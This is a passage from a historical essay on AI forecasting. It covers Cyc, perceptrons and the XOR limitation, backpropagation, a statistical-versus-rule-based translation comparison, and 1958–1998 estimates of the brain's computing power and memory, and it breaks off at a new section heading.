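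Douglas Lenat took the idea much further after trying to build a program that made discoveries. His program AM, finished in 1976, started with about a hundred elementary mathematical concepts and some 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at multiplication and prime numbers, but then made few new discoveries. Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained that AM had benefited from its programming language, in which a small change to a short definition often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. Friedberg's machine had lacked this advantage, and AM had it only because the language suited elementary mathematics. Lenat concluded that a program needs to know a great deal before it can learn much more.

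In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. His team set out to write common-sense knowledge by hand, in a form a computer could draw conclusions from. They focused more on what readers of an encyclopedia already know than on what it contains, for example that people stay dead once they have died, or that a box can't fit inside something smaller than itself. This was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed.

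Lenat planned to spend about ten years having rules written by hand. By the mid-1990s, he expected Cyc to know enough to acquire most further knowledge by reading, with people answering its questions. He expected it eventually to run out of things to read and have to make its own discoveries. In 1986 he estimated that the handwritten part would require 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, little more than a tenth of the labour in Turing's calculation.

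The bet was reasonable if the everyday knowledge a reader needs is limited and people can state most of it. The work would then be large but finite, and a team would have to do it only once. Dreyfus would have denied that people can state most of this knowledge. Even a complete stock of facts would not settle how the program learns from what it reads, so the original problem would remain, although the program would start from a better position.

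Lenat's estimate was far too low. By 2017, Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and facts and had taken well over 1,000 person-years, and people were still adding to it by hand.

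## How did the split between symbolic and statistical methods affect expectations?

Cyc relied on symbolic methods, but many researchers thought statistical methods were more promising. Because they disagreed about how to build human-level machine intelligence, they also disagreed about how much progress had been made towards it. Researchers who favoured symbolic rules saw a better theorem prover as a step forward and a network that could recognise letters as a curiosity, while those who favoured networks held the opposite view.

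The split between symbolic and statistical methods made it harder to forecast human-level machine intelligence from past progress, because researchers didn't agree on what counted as progress. The split didn't by itself make the goal more distant. Since either method might succeed, an outsider who thought both were promising might reasonably have expected success sooner than someone who favored only one.

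### The perceptron in 1958

Rosenblatt (1958) described the perceptron in *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, an article for his laboratory's magazine. The perceptron had light-sensitive points connected at random to "association units", which fed a unit that gave the answer. In the simplest version, half of the association units pushed the answer towards "square" and half towards "circle". A unit gained strength whenever it was active. During training, the experimenter forced the correct answer, which made the active units on that side gain strength faster. A new square would tend to activate units that earlier squares had strengthened, so the machine would usually identify it correctly.

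Rosenblatt calculated that with 100 association units on each side and 100 examples of each shape, the machine should be right 92 per cent of the time on shapes it had seen and 85 per cent on new ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With unlimited training, both figures would settle at 88.7 per cent, and raising them further would take more units. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 had confirmed the main predictions.

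Rosenblatt's claims went well beyond recognising squares and circles. He told readers they were about to witness the birth of a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The version described above could not do this, because without a trainer it eventually gave the same answer to everything. Rosenblatt had recently found a proof that if the strengths gradually decayed, the machine would sort what it saw into meaningful classes by itself. But he was still running simulations of that version, so his boldest claim rested on the proof.

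He thought perceptrons might eventually read handwriting, obey spoken commands, write abstracts of scientific papers, land aircraft and describe unexplored places in space. He placed speech translation one stage beyond what then seemed attainable, and thought it might require a conventional computer to help with the grammar. He expected no practical applications in the immediate future and gave no date for a machine with human abilities. The closest he came to a date was saying that a new field had come of age "whether the next stage takes two years or ten years", but that stage involved only cheaper components and tests on things like speech and faces.

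Newspapers were less careful. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* cites a New York Times headline of 13 July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", as describing the Mark I Perceptron, the machine with 400 light sensors. That machine was not yet finished, and Rosenblatt expected a working model within the next year. Five days before that headline, the Times had reported that the Navy, which was paying for the research, expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

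Rosenblatt could sound a lot like Simon, though. At a symposium that year he called the perceptron the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, quote this in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of *Daedalus*, but they think he was much clearer about the limits of his machines than Simon and Minsky were about the limits of theirs.

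The brothers also quote Rosenblatt's reason for avoiding symbolic methods. A symbolic programmer specifies the behaviour and then designs a program to produce it. Rosenblatt thought it was easier to specify a physical system, such as a network with known parts, and then investigate what it did. That may be a good way to do research, but it makes forecasting hard, because the designer doesn't know in advance what the system will be able to learn.

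### Shannon's separate expectations

In a 1963 article quoted by Muehlhauser, Shannon divided attempts to simulate the brain into three approaches. One, the logical approach, is to find a procedure guaranteed to solve every problem of a given kind. Shannon's example was Hao Wang's theorem prover, which proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in only about three minutes of computing. Shannon noted that some problems have no suitable procedure, and that a programmer must understand a problem in great depth to write one.

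The second approach was heuristic programming. Shannon thought it was "only in its infancy" and expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years. The third was neurological, and he expected few spectacular results from it over the same period unless someone made a breakthrough in understanding nerve cells. Simulated networks had a few thousand cells at most, while he put the number in the brain at ten billion. He said nobody would know how to connect that many even if they had the parts.

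To get a date for human-level machines from these forecasts about methods, a reader would need to know which method could lead to such machines. Shannon expected the fastest progress in heuristic programming, but he suspected that some of the hardest problems needed something else. Two years earlier he had suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which components work in groups and no single component has a job anyone could describe. He thought the hardware would probably be ready within a decade if someone solved the theoretical problem, but that the design might be "very difficult for humans to invent".

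### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) is mainly a geometry book about which patterns a simple network can recognise and what resources it needs to do so. The smallest pattern such a network can't recognise is XOR ("exclusive or"), which requires detecting whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, differ.

Call the weights on the two inputs *a* and *b*, and the threshold for a yes *t*. To get all four cases right, the network has to satisfy four conditions:

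| Inputs | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | no | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 and 0 | yes | *a* > *t* |
| 0 and 1 | yes | *b* > *t* |
| 1 and 1 | no | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

The two middle conditions together imply *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*. But the last condition requires *a* + *b* to be at most *t*, so no choice of weights works and more training can't help.

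XOR is the two-point case of parity, the question of whether an odd number of points on a grid are lit. A perceptron like Rosenblatt's has fixed association units that can respond to combinations of points before the adjustable weights are applied. Minsky and Papert proved that it still cannot compute parity unless at least one of those units is connected to every point on the grid, which means all 400 on a grid of 400 sensors. Deciding whether a figure is in one piece or several also becomes extremely demanding as the grid grows, whereas a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares.

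A network with a second layer of adjustable weights can compute XOR. One intermediate unit switches on if at least one input is 1, another only if both are, and the output unit switches on if the first is on and the second is off. These intermediate units are now called hidden units. The theorems about one-layer perceptrons do not apply to networks that can adjust their hidden units.

Multilayer networks were hard to train because the trainer knows what the output should be but not what the hidden units should do. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. The Dreyfus brothers complain that the mathematical part of Minsky and Papert's book ignored Rosenblatt's chapters on multilayer machines, which included a proof that one learning method for them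 would converge.

### Did the book end the research?

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, as quoted by Muehlhauser, says that funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing" after Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out. The Dreyfus brothers give a similar account but also suggest a motive. They say Minsky and Papert ran a laboratory that was competing with the perceptron projects for money, and began circulating drafts of the book around 1965. By 1970, the brothers say, only a few badly funded projects were left, and Rosenblatt had trouble getting his work published.

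In his Daedalus essay, Papert admits to "some hostility" behind the research, and to thinking that misleading applications of networks were wasting money and effort. But he says that more than half of the book is about surprising things perceptrons *can* do. He thinks other researchers took the limits of one kind of network as evidence against all networks because they were looking for one mechanism that would explain everything.

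The book can't be the whole explanation, because people had doubts before it appeared. Six years earlier, Shannon had expected little from networks in the near future. Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had tried Rosenblatt's scheme, with generally disappointing results, though they were not neutral. The Dreyfus brothers add that a perceptron needed an immense amount of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while symbolic programs were proving theorems with comparatively little. Most people assumed that proving theorems was the more important achievement. Neither Papert nor the brothers give funding figures by year, so it is hard to say how much funding networks would have lost without the book.

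Minsky and Papert said that perceptrons worked well on very simple problems and got rapidly worse on harder ones, and three years later Lighthill said nearly the same of symbolic heuristic programs. Symbolic researchers still kept most of the laboratories, journals and students. Respondents to the 1972 poll therefore gave their forecasts when the statistical approach looked like a dead end. In a 1983 history of the field, Newell wrote that the dispute between symbols and numbers was "certainly not alive now".

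### What backpropagation added

Neural network research revived in the mid-1980s. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, published backpropagation, a practical method for training a network's hidden units. Paul Werbos had described the idea in a 1974 thesis, but few people had noticed.

The method starts by running an example through the network and measuring the error *E*, the difference between the output and the correct answer. It then works backwards from the output. An output unit's share of the blame depends directly on its error. A hidden unit's share depends on the blame assigned to the units it feeds, and on how strong its connections to them are. From this the program can calculate, for every weight *w*, how much a small change in *w* would change *E*, and it adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

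new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The method requires units whose output rises smoothly. With Rosenblatt's all-or-nothing units, a small change in a weight usually leaves the output the same, so the program can't use it to determine which direction is better.

Backpropagation solves part of the credit-assignment problem that had worried Minsky in 1961, because it calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. It also lets a network form its own features, which Samuel's checkers program could not do. Hinton trained one network on relationships in two family trees without giving it people's generations or nationalities. The Dreyfus brothers report that some of its hidden units came to correspond roughly to such features, but most had no meaning a person could name.

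The demonstrations were tiny. In one, a network learned XOR after being shown examples 2,232 times, although there are only four possible examples. Papert thought believers would see this as proof that networks were alive again and sceptics would reply "but barely". He asked why it took so long. A network can easily learn to output yes for either "1 and 0" or "0 and 1", but learning both is harder. He and Minsky had proved for perceptrons that combining two tasks in this way can multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor. Nobody had shown that the new networks would avoid this on problems of realistic size.

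Papert also rejected the usual explanation for the revival, that computers had become fast enough. The influential demonstrations ran on small machines and, he wrote, "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He attributed the excitement to a change in intellectual fashion. If he was right about the computers, the method had been feasible for sixteen years, and a forecaster could not have predicted its arrival from hardware alone.

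### Making a mind or modelling the brain

By 1988 each side had a theory of why it would succeed. Papert's essay describes Newell as believing he was close to a universal mechanism, in which all knowledge takes the form of rules in a certain kind of program. The connectionists, as supporters of neural networks called themselves, thought they were further from a universal mechanism but were confident that networks would provide one.

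Papert didn't expect either the symbolic or the statistical camp to win. A molecular biologist may discover how life began, he wrote, but this won't explain why tigers have stripes. In the same way, every kind of thinking might depend on nerve cells, or on rules, but that wouldn't explain how falling in love differs from playing chess. He thought AI should study the differences between kinds of knowledge. If he was right, there was no single breakthrough to wait for, and progress in one kind of thinking would be a poor guide to when the others would follow.

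The Dreyfus brothers described the split as one between making a mind and modelling the brain. Newell and Simon had claimed that a physical symbol system, meaning a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligence. If such a system is necessary, a neural network could be generally intelligent only if analysis showed that it was manipulating symbols. Someone who accepted this had little reason to move a forecast earlier because of anything a neural network did.

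Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought the symbolic programme was failing, and they gave a new example to support Hubert's old objection to explicit rules. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years may learn how they behave in thousands of typical cases without having any theory of physics. The Dreyfuses argued that neural networks, at least, do not need such a theory to start with either.

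The Dreyfus brothers weren't optimistic about networks either. A useful network has to generalize, and there is usually more than one way to do that, as Kelly and Selfridge had shown with number sequences. Designers got the generalizations they wanted by building networks that could only generalize in approved ways. The brothers objected that this put the designer's intelligence into the network and left it unable to adapt to a new context. They suggested that a network might need the size and structure of a human brain, a similar body, and human needs and emotions to share our sense of which cases are alike. They concluded that both approaches had "a very long way to go" but gave no date. This conclusion fits Hubert Dreyfus's earlier criticism of AI.

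### The Churchlands and Minsky

The philosophers Churchland and Churchland were more hopeful. *Could a Machine Think?*, their January 1990 article in *Scientific American*, agreed that a symbolic program could in principle reproduce any pattern of human behaviour that follows a rule, given enough memory and time. They still thought the prospects of classical AI, their name for the symbolic approach, were "poor". Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet programs took far longer than an animal to recognise objects. Giving a program more knowledge slowed it further, because it had more to search through to find the relevant part.

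The Churchlands blamed this on the wrong architecture. The retina sends almost a million signals to the brain at once, and the brain processes them together. They claimed that a network's speed does not depend on how many units are in each layer or on how complicated its task is. That is true only if all the units physically exist and work simultaneously, and it excludes training time. Most networks in 1990 were programs on ordinary computers, which calculated one unit after another, so the parallel design did not make them faster. The Churchlands conceded that symbolic machines would always be better at long chains of simple steps. They called artificial intelligence in a massively parallel machine "a compelling and discernible prospect", but did not say when it might be achieved.

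Minsky argued the next year for using both neural networks and symbolic programs. Networks are good at recognising patterns and weighing many small pieces of evidence, but what they learn is spread across thousands of numbers, in a form that other parts of a machine can hardly use. Symbolic programs can reason about goals and causes, but they fail when a situation doesn't quite fit their rules. Minsky already doubted that any single method was best, so he wanted the machine to have a way of deciding when to use each. His advice is sensible, but it makes forecasting harder, because a forecast then has to allow for inventing a system for choosing between methods as well as the methods themselves.

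### A test on French newspapers

The two approaches met directly in machine translation. In the late 1980s, a group at IBM that had worked on speech recognition began to build Candide, a program that learned to translate French into English from the records of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages. For a French sentence *f*, it looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

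P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The first term is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, which the program estimated from how often words follow one another. The second is the probability that *f* would be the French for *e*, which it estimated from the paired sentences. The method was statistical but didn't use a neural network. Its main competitor was Systran, a commercial system whose developers had been writing dictionaries and rules since the 1960s.

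The US Defense Department's research agency tested both on French newspaper articles. Judges scored how well the output read as English (fluency) and how much of the meaning survived (adequacy), on a scale from 0 to 1. The IBM group published these results in 1994:

| Translator | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
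| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Human | – | 0.833 | – | 0.840 |

Candide produced better English than Systran but was less faithful to the French, which looks a lot like the smoothly worded mistakes Bar-Hillel had worried about. But Candide's designers had matched much of Systran's quality in a few years, and Candide's adequacy was improving faster. Comparisons between the two years are rough because the agency was still revising its methods.

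Supporters of either approach could have found this table encouraging. It compared both with a human translator, a comparison mostly missing from the arguments of the 1980s. But it covered only one task, so extrapolating the scores to the human level would have predicted only when machines would translate newspapers as well as a person.

### Where the dates came from

Most of the early dates, including Simon's and Minsky's, came from the symbolic side. On the statistical side, neither Rosenblatt nor the Churchlands gave a date for human-level machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of forecasts, which Muehlhauser examined, contains only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from hardware by comparing the power of computers with an estimate of the brain's, which did not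 require choosing between symbolic and statistical methods.

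## How much computing power was a human-level machine thought to need?

Researchers had to estimate the brain's computing power indirectly, because a brain doesn't execute instructions or have a memory of known size. They started from something they could count or test, such as nerve cells or the results of memory experiments, and multiplied it by several guesses. Between the 1970s and 1998, their estimates of the brain's speed ranged from less than 10¹² to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Their estimates of its memory varied even more.

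### How much does a person store?

The mathematician John von Neumann made the largest estimate, in a book published in 1958, the year after he died. He supposed that a nerve cell can take in about 14 distinct impressions a second, each worth one binary digit. With 10¹⁰ cells and a life of 2 × 10⁹ seconds, or a little over sixty years, this gives

14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ binary digits

This figure is the size of a person's memory only if the brain never loses anything. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle described it as a count of all the impulses in a lifetime and thought it almost certainly too high. By the same method, a telephone exchange would have an enormous memory, because every call it had ever connected would count.

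Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research studied what people can remember instead of the brain's cells. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes or days later. According to Merkle, many of the tests used multiple-choice questions so that even a vague memory would count. Landauer corrected for lucky guesses by comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent learning and got about two bits a second for every kind of material.

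At that rate, sixty-odd years of continuous learning would total about 4 × 10⁹ bits. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) also gave estimates that allowed for forgetting, which were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Turing had guessed the same figure in 1950 for a machine that could play the imitation game.

Merkle thought Landauer's result meant that we could build a device with human abilities using "little more hardware than we now have", if we knew how to organise it. I don't think that follows. As Merkle acknowledged, the experiments did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, or the working memory people use while thinking. They also couldn't measure whatever structure a brain has at birth. Landauer (1988) made this limitation clear in his title, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. He also speculated that people can retrieve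 facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than it needs to store them. If he was right, a machine with 125 megabytes might hold everything a person has learned and still be unable to use it as a person does.

### A million PDP-10s

Moravec became interested in computing speed because his own programs were slow. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, he was trying to steer a vehicle around obstacles with a television camera, and his program took several minutes to process each picture. In his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), he argued that the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, was about a million times less powerful than the brain, a figure he reached in two ways.

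One calculation used vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated what the eye sees as an image with a million points. He took the visual part of the brain to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges. At ten images a second, the whole system would perform 10,000 of these operations every second. A carefully written PDP-10 program took at least 160 seconds to perform one, so the computer was too slow by a factor of

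10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

Moravec then reduced this figure to 100,000, because a computer does not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. The weakest assumption is that the deeper layers do the same amount of work as the retina, since nobody knew what most of them did.

His other calculation used information theory. If a system can change to any of *N* equally likely states in a time *t*, Moravec defined its computing power as

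log₂ *N* / *t*

Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and each can switch between firing and not firing every thousandth of a second. That gives 40 × 10¹² bits a second. An instruction on a PDP-10 computer can lead to about 2²⁷ different next states in a millionth of a second, which gives 27 million bits a second. He reduced this to 8.5 million, mainly because different sequences of instructions often lead to the same result. Dividing the brain's figure by the computer's reduced figure gives 4.7 million, which he rounded to "about a million".

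This formula measures how unpredictably a system can change, not how much useful work it does. The comparison is also lopsided because Moravec counted individual neurons in the brain but whole instructions in the computer. He pointed out that a processor made of 100,000 electronic switches that can each change in a ten-millionth of a second would have a potential power of 10¹² bits a second if one could rewire it freely for each task. By that measure, the gap between a computer and the brain falls from a factor of millions to a factor of 40.

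### Counting neurons and synapses

Jacob Schwartz's 1988 essay in Daedalus contains a much larger estimate. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses, and Schwartz allowed 10,000 of them for each of 100 billion neurons. He guessed that one byte could represent a synapse's long-term strength and four more its short-term chemical state. Each neuron would then combine 10,000 bytes of input with about 40,000 bytes describing its synapses, 100 times a second. He put the arithmetic for this at roughly 10 million operations a second, so the whole brain would need

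10¹¹ neurons × 10⁷ operations = 10¹⁸ operations a second

Schwartz said that such figures were uncertain by a factor of about 100. The much bigger uncertainty is whether a machine would have to reproduce all this activity. He accepted that a rate "many orders of magnitude lower" might be enough if someone could discover what the activity was for. In the same essay, he made an estimate that counted only the signals neurons send out. At 100 bits a second per neuron, he got 10¹³ bits a second for the whole brain, which is close to Moravec's 40 × 10¹².

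His memory figures are not quite consistent. One byte for each of 10¹⁵ synapses is 10¹⁵ bytes, but he gives the brain's long-term memory as ten times that. The larger figure would be right for a brain with a trillion neurons, which he mentions as a possibility.

In another essay in the same issue, David Waltz seems to have used the trillion figure. He took Schwartz's estimate of the brain's memory, 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, or four bytes for each of 10¹⁶ synapses. Waltz worked for Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors that he thought was probably the fastest in the world. It could handle about 3.6 × 10¹² bits a second and hold two gigabytes. Waltz calculated that it fell short of the brain by a factor of about 20 million in both speed and memory. Five linked machines would have cost $20 million and still fallen short by a factor of 4 million.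 At the prices of the time, enough memory to match a brain would have cost about $20 trillion, roughly ten times the US national debt.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a simpler calculation in the late 1990s. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second. He treated this as an upper bound and said the true value might be much lower. The firing rate could easily be too high, because an average of 100 signals a second would require most of the brain to be very active all the time. In 1989, Merkle assumed about ten signals a second and 10¹⁵ synapses, which gave 10¹⁶ synapse operations a second.

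### What the brain's energy supply allows

Since brains use energy to send signals, their energy supply limits how many signals they can send. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, tried to work out this limit. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and an impulse jumps from one gap to the next. The membrane at each gap and along the next insulated stretch stores electric charge like a small capacitor, and the impulse discharges it. Merkle put the capacitance *C* at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and the voltage *V* at 0.11, so the energy for one jump is

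½ × *C* × *V*² = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

The brain consumes about 25 watts, and Merkle assumed that about 10 of them go to useful computation. Dividing 10 watts by the energy of one jump gives at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

Merkle needed the average distance between synapses to convert jumps into synapse operations. A person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row, and the signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time. He concluded that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre, so one jump corresponds to one synapse operation.

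Merkle's argument is weakest where he counts the synapses along a single route, because nerve fibres branch and one impulse can reach thousands of other neurons. The number of synapse operations could therefore be much larger than the number of jumps. A computer might also need several instructions to imitate each synapse operation, so a limit on the brain's signals is not a limit on the computing speed needed to simulate them.

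Basic physics sets a much looser limit on the brain's computing power. In his 1976 essay, Moravec calculated that processing 40 × 10¹² bits a second, his estimate for the brain, could in principle take as little as about a ten-millionth of a watt. The brain uses about 40 watts, so anyone who assumed it was as efficient as physics permits would overestimate its computing power by a factor of several hundred million. Merkle's limit is more informative because he started from the energy that real nerve fibres use.

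Merkle compared the energy calculation with his synapse count and an estimate based on the retina, and estimated the brain's raw computing power at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations a second.

### Scaling up the retina

The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and neuroscientists understand what it does better than they understand almost any other part of the nervous system. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used it to estimate how much work a given amount of brain tissue does. The million fibres of the optic nerve each carry a signal about one patch of the image, for example that there is an edge there or that something is moving. Robot vision programs can detect edges and motion too, and they need about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina processes about ten images a second, so a computer that did the same job would need

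1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images = 10⁹ instructions a second

which is 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and multiplied:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The 1,000 MIPS figure is the better supported of the two numbers, because programmers had written the vision programs and could count the instructions. But it covers only the edge and motion detection that Moravec chose to compare, and a retina may do other useful things. The factor of 100,000 is much more doubtful, because by Moravec's own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion compared with 100 million). Using that ratio would reduce his estimate to 1 million MIPS. Merkle also scaled up from the retina, but by the number of neurons, and he was less sure how many the brain has. He estimated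 between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Moravec could reply that size is the better measure because a neuron in the brain may have many more connections than one in the retina. But he also seems to have underestimated the retina's size. The retina lines most of the inside of an eyeball more than two centimetres across and has an area of about 11 square centimetres, whereas he described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. With the correct area and his thickness, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate of the computing power needed falls to 3 million MIPS. Moravec thought the most powerful supercomputers of 1998 could already reach "a few million".

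Moravec offered two checks on his figure of 100 million MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain has 100 million megabytes of memory, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers had kept to roughly that ratio for decades, but he explained that this was because customers disliked machines that were too slow for their memory or had too little memory for their speed. It's hard to see why evolution should have followed the same rule. Schwartz's synapse count was also ten times higher than Moravec's.

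The other check used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, calculated that its special chips examined 200 million positions a second, and that an ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each. That makes Deep Blue equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent reason to expect that fraction. If he had estimated the brain at 3 billion MIPS, the fraction would have been a thousandth, which would also have sounded plausible.

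Moravec's estimate rose 250-fold between 1976 and 1998, from a million PDP-10s to 100 million MIPS. A PDP-10 performed about 400,000 instructions a second, so a million of them come to 400,000 MIPS. His estimate of the computing needed for vision barely changed. The old program used about 64 instructions for each point in the image, compared with 100 in the later calculation. Nearly all of the increase came from the scaling. In 1976 he multiplied one simple operation by a thousand layers to get the visual system, whereas in 1998 he multiplied the retina's computation by 100,000 to get the whole brain.

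### How far short were the machines?

The table compares the estimates with large computers of about the same date. I have rounded the shortfalls, and comparing with a somewhat faster machine would change them by only a small factor.

| Year | Estimate by | Brain | Computer | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory** | | | | |
| 1958 | Von Neumann | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ bytes | IBM 704: 150 kilobytes | 200 trillion |
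| 1986 | Landauer | 125 megabytes | Cray-2: 2 gigabytes | none |
| 1988 | Schwartz | 10¹⁶ bytes | Cray-2: 2 gigabytes | 5 million |
| 1988 | Waltz | 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes | Connection Machine: 2 gigabytes | 20 million |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10¹⁴ bytes | ASCI Red: 600 gigabytes | 170 |
| **Throughput per second** | | | | |
| 1976 | Moravec | 4 × 10¹¹ instructions | Largest scientific computers: 4 × 10⁷ | 10,000 |
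| 1988 | Schwartz | 10¹⁸ operations | Cray-2: 2 × 10⁹ | 500 million |
| 1988 | Waltz | 7 × 10¹⁹ bits | Connection Machine: 3.6 × 10¹² | 20 million |
| 1989 | Merkle | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations | Cray-2: 2 × 10⁹ | 5,000 to 5 million |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10¹⁷ operations | ASCI Red: 10¹² | 100,000 |
| 1998 | Moravec | 10¹⁴ instructions | ASCI Red: 10¹² | 100 |

An instruction, a synapse operation and a multiplication are different amounts of work, so estimates of the shortfall that differ by a factor of ten may be consistent. Differences of a factor of a million are too large to explain that way.

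AI researchers had much less computing power than the table suggests, because they rarely used the largest machines. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimates that the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became much cheaper in those years, but laboratories also spent less on each machine, moving from computers that cost millions of dollars to workstations that cost about $10,000. By his estimate for the brain, a researcher with one of those workstations needed 100 million times more power to match it.

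### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of throughput differed mainly over whether a machine has to simulate neurons or only do what groups of neurons do. Schwartz and Moravec both assumed 100 billion neurons. Schwartz allowed each one 10 million operations a second, for a total of 10¹⁸, while Moravec allowed only 1,000 instructions a second, for a total of 10¹⁴. Moravec said that 1,000 was probably not enough to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for very efficient programs that would do the job of about a thousand neurons together.

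Simulating a processor's switches can take far more computing power than doing the processor's work. A simulation of the PDP-10's 100,000 switches, each changing up to ten million times a second, would have to track as many as 10¹² changes a second. Another computer could do the same work with about 400,000 instructions a second, 2.5 million times fewer. A brain might be similar if much of what its neurons do is just how living cells happen to carry out a simpler calculation.

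A later report from Open Philanthropy calls these two approaches the mechanistic method and the functional method. The mechanistic method gives a high figure but requires less of programmers, who would have to copy the brain's mechanisms but not necessarily understand what they achieve. The functional method gives a low figure that is useful only if someone can write the efficient programs. Programmers had done this for edge detection, but nobody in 1998 knew what a program for understanding a story or planning a journey would look like, let alone whether it would be as efficient as the vision programs.

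Even with a perfect program, the computing power needed depends on the type of machine. Moravec thought a general-purpose computer might use ten times the resources of one designed for a single task. He also estimated that people can imitate a general-purpose computer at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second, which is about how fast a person can follow a program by hand. A brain equivalent to a 100 million MIPS computer at seeing and moving is therefore equivalent to an extremely slow one at arithmetic, so no single number can describe its power for every purpose.

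In June 1989, Merkle replied in an internet newsgroup to Thomas Donaldson, who had read his paper on the brain's computing power. Donaldson thought he might find reasons to doubt the estimate by a factor of ten, but he called that "trivia" and wanted to know what the estimate signified. The question matters because fast enough hardware is useless without the right software. Merkle called software "a major challenge" in his article that August, and Waltz expected hardware to be the easiest part of the job.

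### Running a mind or training one

All of these throughput estimates cover what a working brain does each second and leave out the computation needed to get it into that state. This omission matters a great deal if the machine has to learn most of what it knows, as Turing had proposed and Waltz thought unavoidable.

Waltz warned that a machine with the power of a brain and a suitable initial structure might still need twenty years to reach adult competence, as a person does, and that researchers would probably have to run the experiment more than once. He did not estimate the total number of operations. Twenty years at Moravec's rate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second comes to about 6 × 10²² instructions for one attempt, or about 6 × 10²⁶ at Schwartz's rate.

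Moravec distinguished training from use. He noted that each child has to learn everything individually, but that a robot's makers can copy what it has learned to all the others. He imagined large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, working through the training examples. A factory computer 1,000 times as fast as his figure for the brain could do twenty years of processing in about a week, provided it had recorded examples and didn't have to wait for events in the real world. But he did not include the factory computer in his estimate of what a human-level machine would need. Someone who extrapolated to 100 million MIPS was therefore predicting when people could run such a machine. The first one might come later, because training it could require a much bigger computer.

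Even the twenty-year calculation could be far too low, because it assumes the machine learns as efficiently as a child. Waltz noted that the neural networks of the 1980s generally needed tens of thousands of trials to learn moderately complex behaviour. He also noted that babies have a lot of structure from the start. At two months they are surprised when an object vanishes or seems to pass through another, before they can have learned about objects by handling them. Evolution produced that structure over hundreds of millions of years, and none of these authors estimated how much computing it would take to find a substitute.

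## After 1973, who still gave dates and who refused?

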